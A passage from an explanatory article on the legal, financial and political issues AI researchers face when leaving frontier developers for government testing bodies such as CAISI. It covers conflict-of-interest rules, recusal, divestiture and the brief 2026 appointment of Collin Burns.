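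California's SB 53 has since added some legal protection, but only for staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers can't stop them from telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger, or punish them for it. The law does not cover talking to the press. A researcher who trains models might have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

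Anyone moving to a public body should ask the company to confirm in writing that their exit agreement doesn't restrict official reports, evidence to legislators or contact with regulators.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

In the United States, section 208 of the federal criminal code bars government employees from taking part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. Shares owned by a spouse or minor child count too. Holdings of up to $15,000 are exempt when the matter involves particular companies, but only if the shares are publicly traded.

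Under a separate ethics rule, federal employees should stay out of cases to which a former employer is a party for a year after leaving it, if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. An ethics official can authorise an exception. The period is two years if the company knew about the government job and gave the person more than $10,000 outside its normal pay scheme. A company that lets a departing researcher keep unvested shares as a favour could therefore lengthen the restriction and make the researcher less useful to the government.

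New staff at CAISI must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after that. But Section 208 applies from the first day, so they should talk to the ethics office before accepting the job.

British rules give the employer more discretion. The Civil Service Management Code requires civil servants to declare any shares whose value they could increase through their official position, and to follow their department's instructions on keeping or selling them. EU staff rules forbid employees to keep a stake in a company under their institution's authority if the stake is large enough to impair their independence. The European Commission can fine AI developers, so a specialist who joined the Commission's AI Office with a large holding in one would probably have to sell it.

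These rules don't apply to hiring by private evaluators such as METR, so applicants there should ask to see the organisation's written policy on equity and recusal (stepping aside from a case).

### An example: joining CAISI with a developer's shares

Suppose a researcher leaves a private AI developer on 1 January 2027 with $800,000 in vested shares and joins CAISI a month later. The table shows what she could work on under the American rules.

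| Task | If she keeps the shares | If she sells them |
|---|---|---|
| Testing her former employer's new model | Barred | Normally off limits until January 2028, unless an ethics official authorises it |
| Testing a rival's model | Barred if the result would directly and predictably affect her former employer's finances | Allowed |
| Writing a testing standard for the few frontier developers | Barred if it would directly and predictably affect her former employer's finances | Allowed |
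| Studying how token budgets affect test scores in general | Usually allowed | Allowed |

**Recusal** would let her keep the shares, but she would have to hand the barred cases to colleagues and not advise on them. CAISI works with at least five developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI), according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. If it divided its work evenly among these five, she would have to give up a fifth of it to avoid one company. She could have to give up much more if the ethics office decided that results on rivals also affected her shares.

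Selling her shares would remove the financial conflict, but she would still be a recent former employee of the company. It might also create a large tax bill. Suppose the shares were worth $200,000 when she received them and paid income tax on them. Her gain would be $600,000, and at a 20% rate she would owe $120,000. The government can postpone this tax with a certificate of divestiture if she puts the proceeds into Treasury bonds or diversified funds. She must already be a federal employee and must get the certificate before selling, so she couldn't postpone the tax on shares she sold before her first day. If her former employer restricts sales, she would have to recuse herself until she found a permitted buyer.

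**A waiver** would let her keep the shares and still do the work. The official responsible for her appointment would have to find in writing that her stake was too small to be likely to affect her integrity. That finding is plausible for $20,000 in shares but hard to defend for $800,000. During the first year, she would also need authorisation to work on a case involving a former employer.

Senior officials can receive waivers too. The venture capitalist David Sacks received them in 2025 to work on White House policy for AI and cryptocurrency while keeping some related investments. Mitchell (2026) reports in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that he was a special government employee, a temporary status that limited him to 130 days of service.

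At UK AISI, the researcher's department would decide case by case. It might well divide her work in much the same way, but selling the shares wouldn't necessarily free her to test her old employer's models.

### Clearance, and going back to industry

Citizenship or residence requirements can rule out a job. CAISI employs only Americans, and many intelligence-related posts in Britain require years of residence. Security vetting can take months. American investigators ask about foreign contacts, debts and drug use, and a researcher from an international AI team may have many foreign friends to report. These contacts don't automatically disqualify anyone. Resigning before the clearance arrives is risky if the offer depends on it.

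CAISI also requires a drug test and, for men born after 1959, registration with Selective Service, the US register for a possible military draft. Men who immigrated young may not know they had to register.

People who take a public post can later return to industry, with some restrictions. While US officials are negotiating for a job with a company, 18 U.S.C. § 208 bars them from working on matters that affect it. After leaving government, they can usually work for the company but can never represent it before the government on a specific case they worked on as officials. British civil servants may need approval for outside jobs for up to two years after leaving, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. Former EU staff must report new jobs for two years, and their old institution can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests.

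In June 2026 OpenAI hired Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, as its head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*.

### Collin Burns and CAISI's changes of director

An appointee who follows the conflict-of-interest rules may still lose the post over a political objection. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he was out within days. He had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile, as cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. When Burns was chosen, Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration because it had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

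Accounts differ on whether Burns had taken up the post. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported on 23 April that he was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected Chris Fall. Her article originally said Burns would leave CAISI, but this was later corrected. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that he started on Monday and that the White House pushed him out on Thursday. MeriTalk counts him as a director who resigned, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the director was "hired and then fired within days".

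The Commerce Department's account suggests a change of plan before an appointment, while the Post's describes the removal of a sitting director. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since a new employee can spend the first week completing paperwork, and an official who resigns on request has, in practice, lost the job.

The reason is also unconfirmed. The only explanation a Commerce official gave was that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about Burns's work at Anthropic, and one said some senior White House figures had not known about his selection in advance. Ball thought the Anthropic link was obviously the cause. He wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, only to be "rewarded by his country with a punch in the face".

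If Ball is right about the stock, Burns had already made the main financial sacrifice the rules might have required. He would probably still have needed authorisation to handle Anthropic's cases during his first year. That would have been a problem for a director who arrived in the same month as Claude Mythos Preview, but officials could have authorised him or given those cases to a deputy.

Fall, by contrast, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and later worked at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. Before taking over CAISI he was an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary, according to Bennet. He resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department gave Reuters no reason, but a department official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary.

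Arvind Raman became acting director. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University and had become head of NIST only three weeks earlier. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but Raman was still acting director on 8 November, according to the Associated Press.

It was also unclear who oversaw Burns. In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the center six months earlier. Burns was selected around that time. If the report is right, a candidate for director could have had one office's support but not another's. Anyone considering a senior post there should ask who has approved the appointment before giving up shares or moving house.

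### Should testing bodies hire from the companies they test?

Former company staff may favour their old employer out of friendship or because they hope to return. Selling shares doesn't remove either motive, and section 208 covers job negotiations but not private hopes of a job in five years.

Conservative outlets have made this complaint about the Biden administration. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that one of Biden's advisers, Jason Matheny, hired staff who pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. He and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump’s War Department?* quotes a complaint that Biden's AI staff went to work for Anthropic afterwards. These links are a good reason for disclosure but weak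 evidence of favouritism. People who worry about the same risks may support the same policies and want to work for the same company without doing each other favours.

Researchers can also be biased against a former employer. One who resigned in protest might be too ready to believe the worst about the company, and would be no more neutral than someone who left on good terms.

Excluding company staff would leave public bodies short of people who have trained frontier models and know how to get the best performance out of them. Fall and Raman show that the government can find a director elsewhere, but the director doesn't run the tests. A ban on people from one company would be worse than a general ban, because its rivals' former employees could still assess its models. The treatment of Burns may also deter others, since few people will give up shares for a government salary if they think they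 could lose the job in four days because of where they used to work.

The best compromise for testers is probably to hire them but keep them off their former employer's cases for a time. Their colleagues can rerun a test and check the transcripts, so one biased person has limited influence. The compromise works less well for directors, who set priorities across all the cases, and for small teams where half the experts come from the same company.

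Public bodies could make recusal easier to trust by publishing, with each evaluation, whether anyone who helped with it had worked for the developer or held its shares. CAISI's disclosure forms are confidential, so outsiders currently cannot check for these ties.
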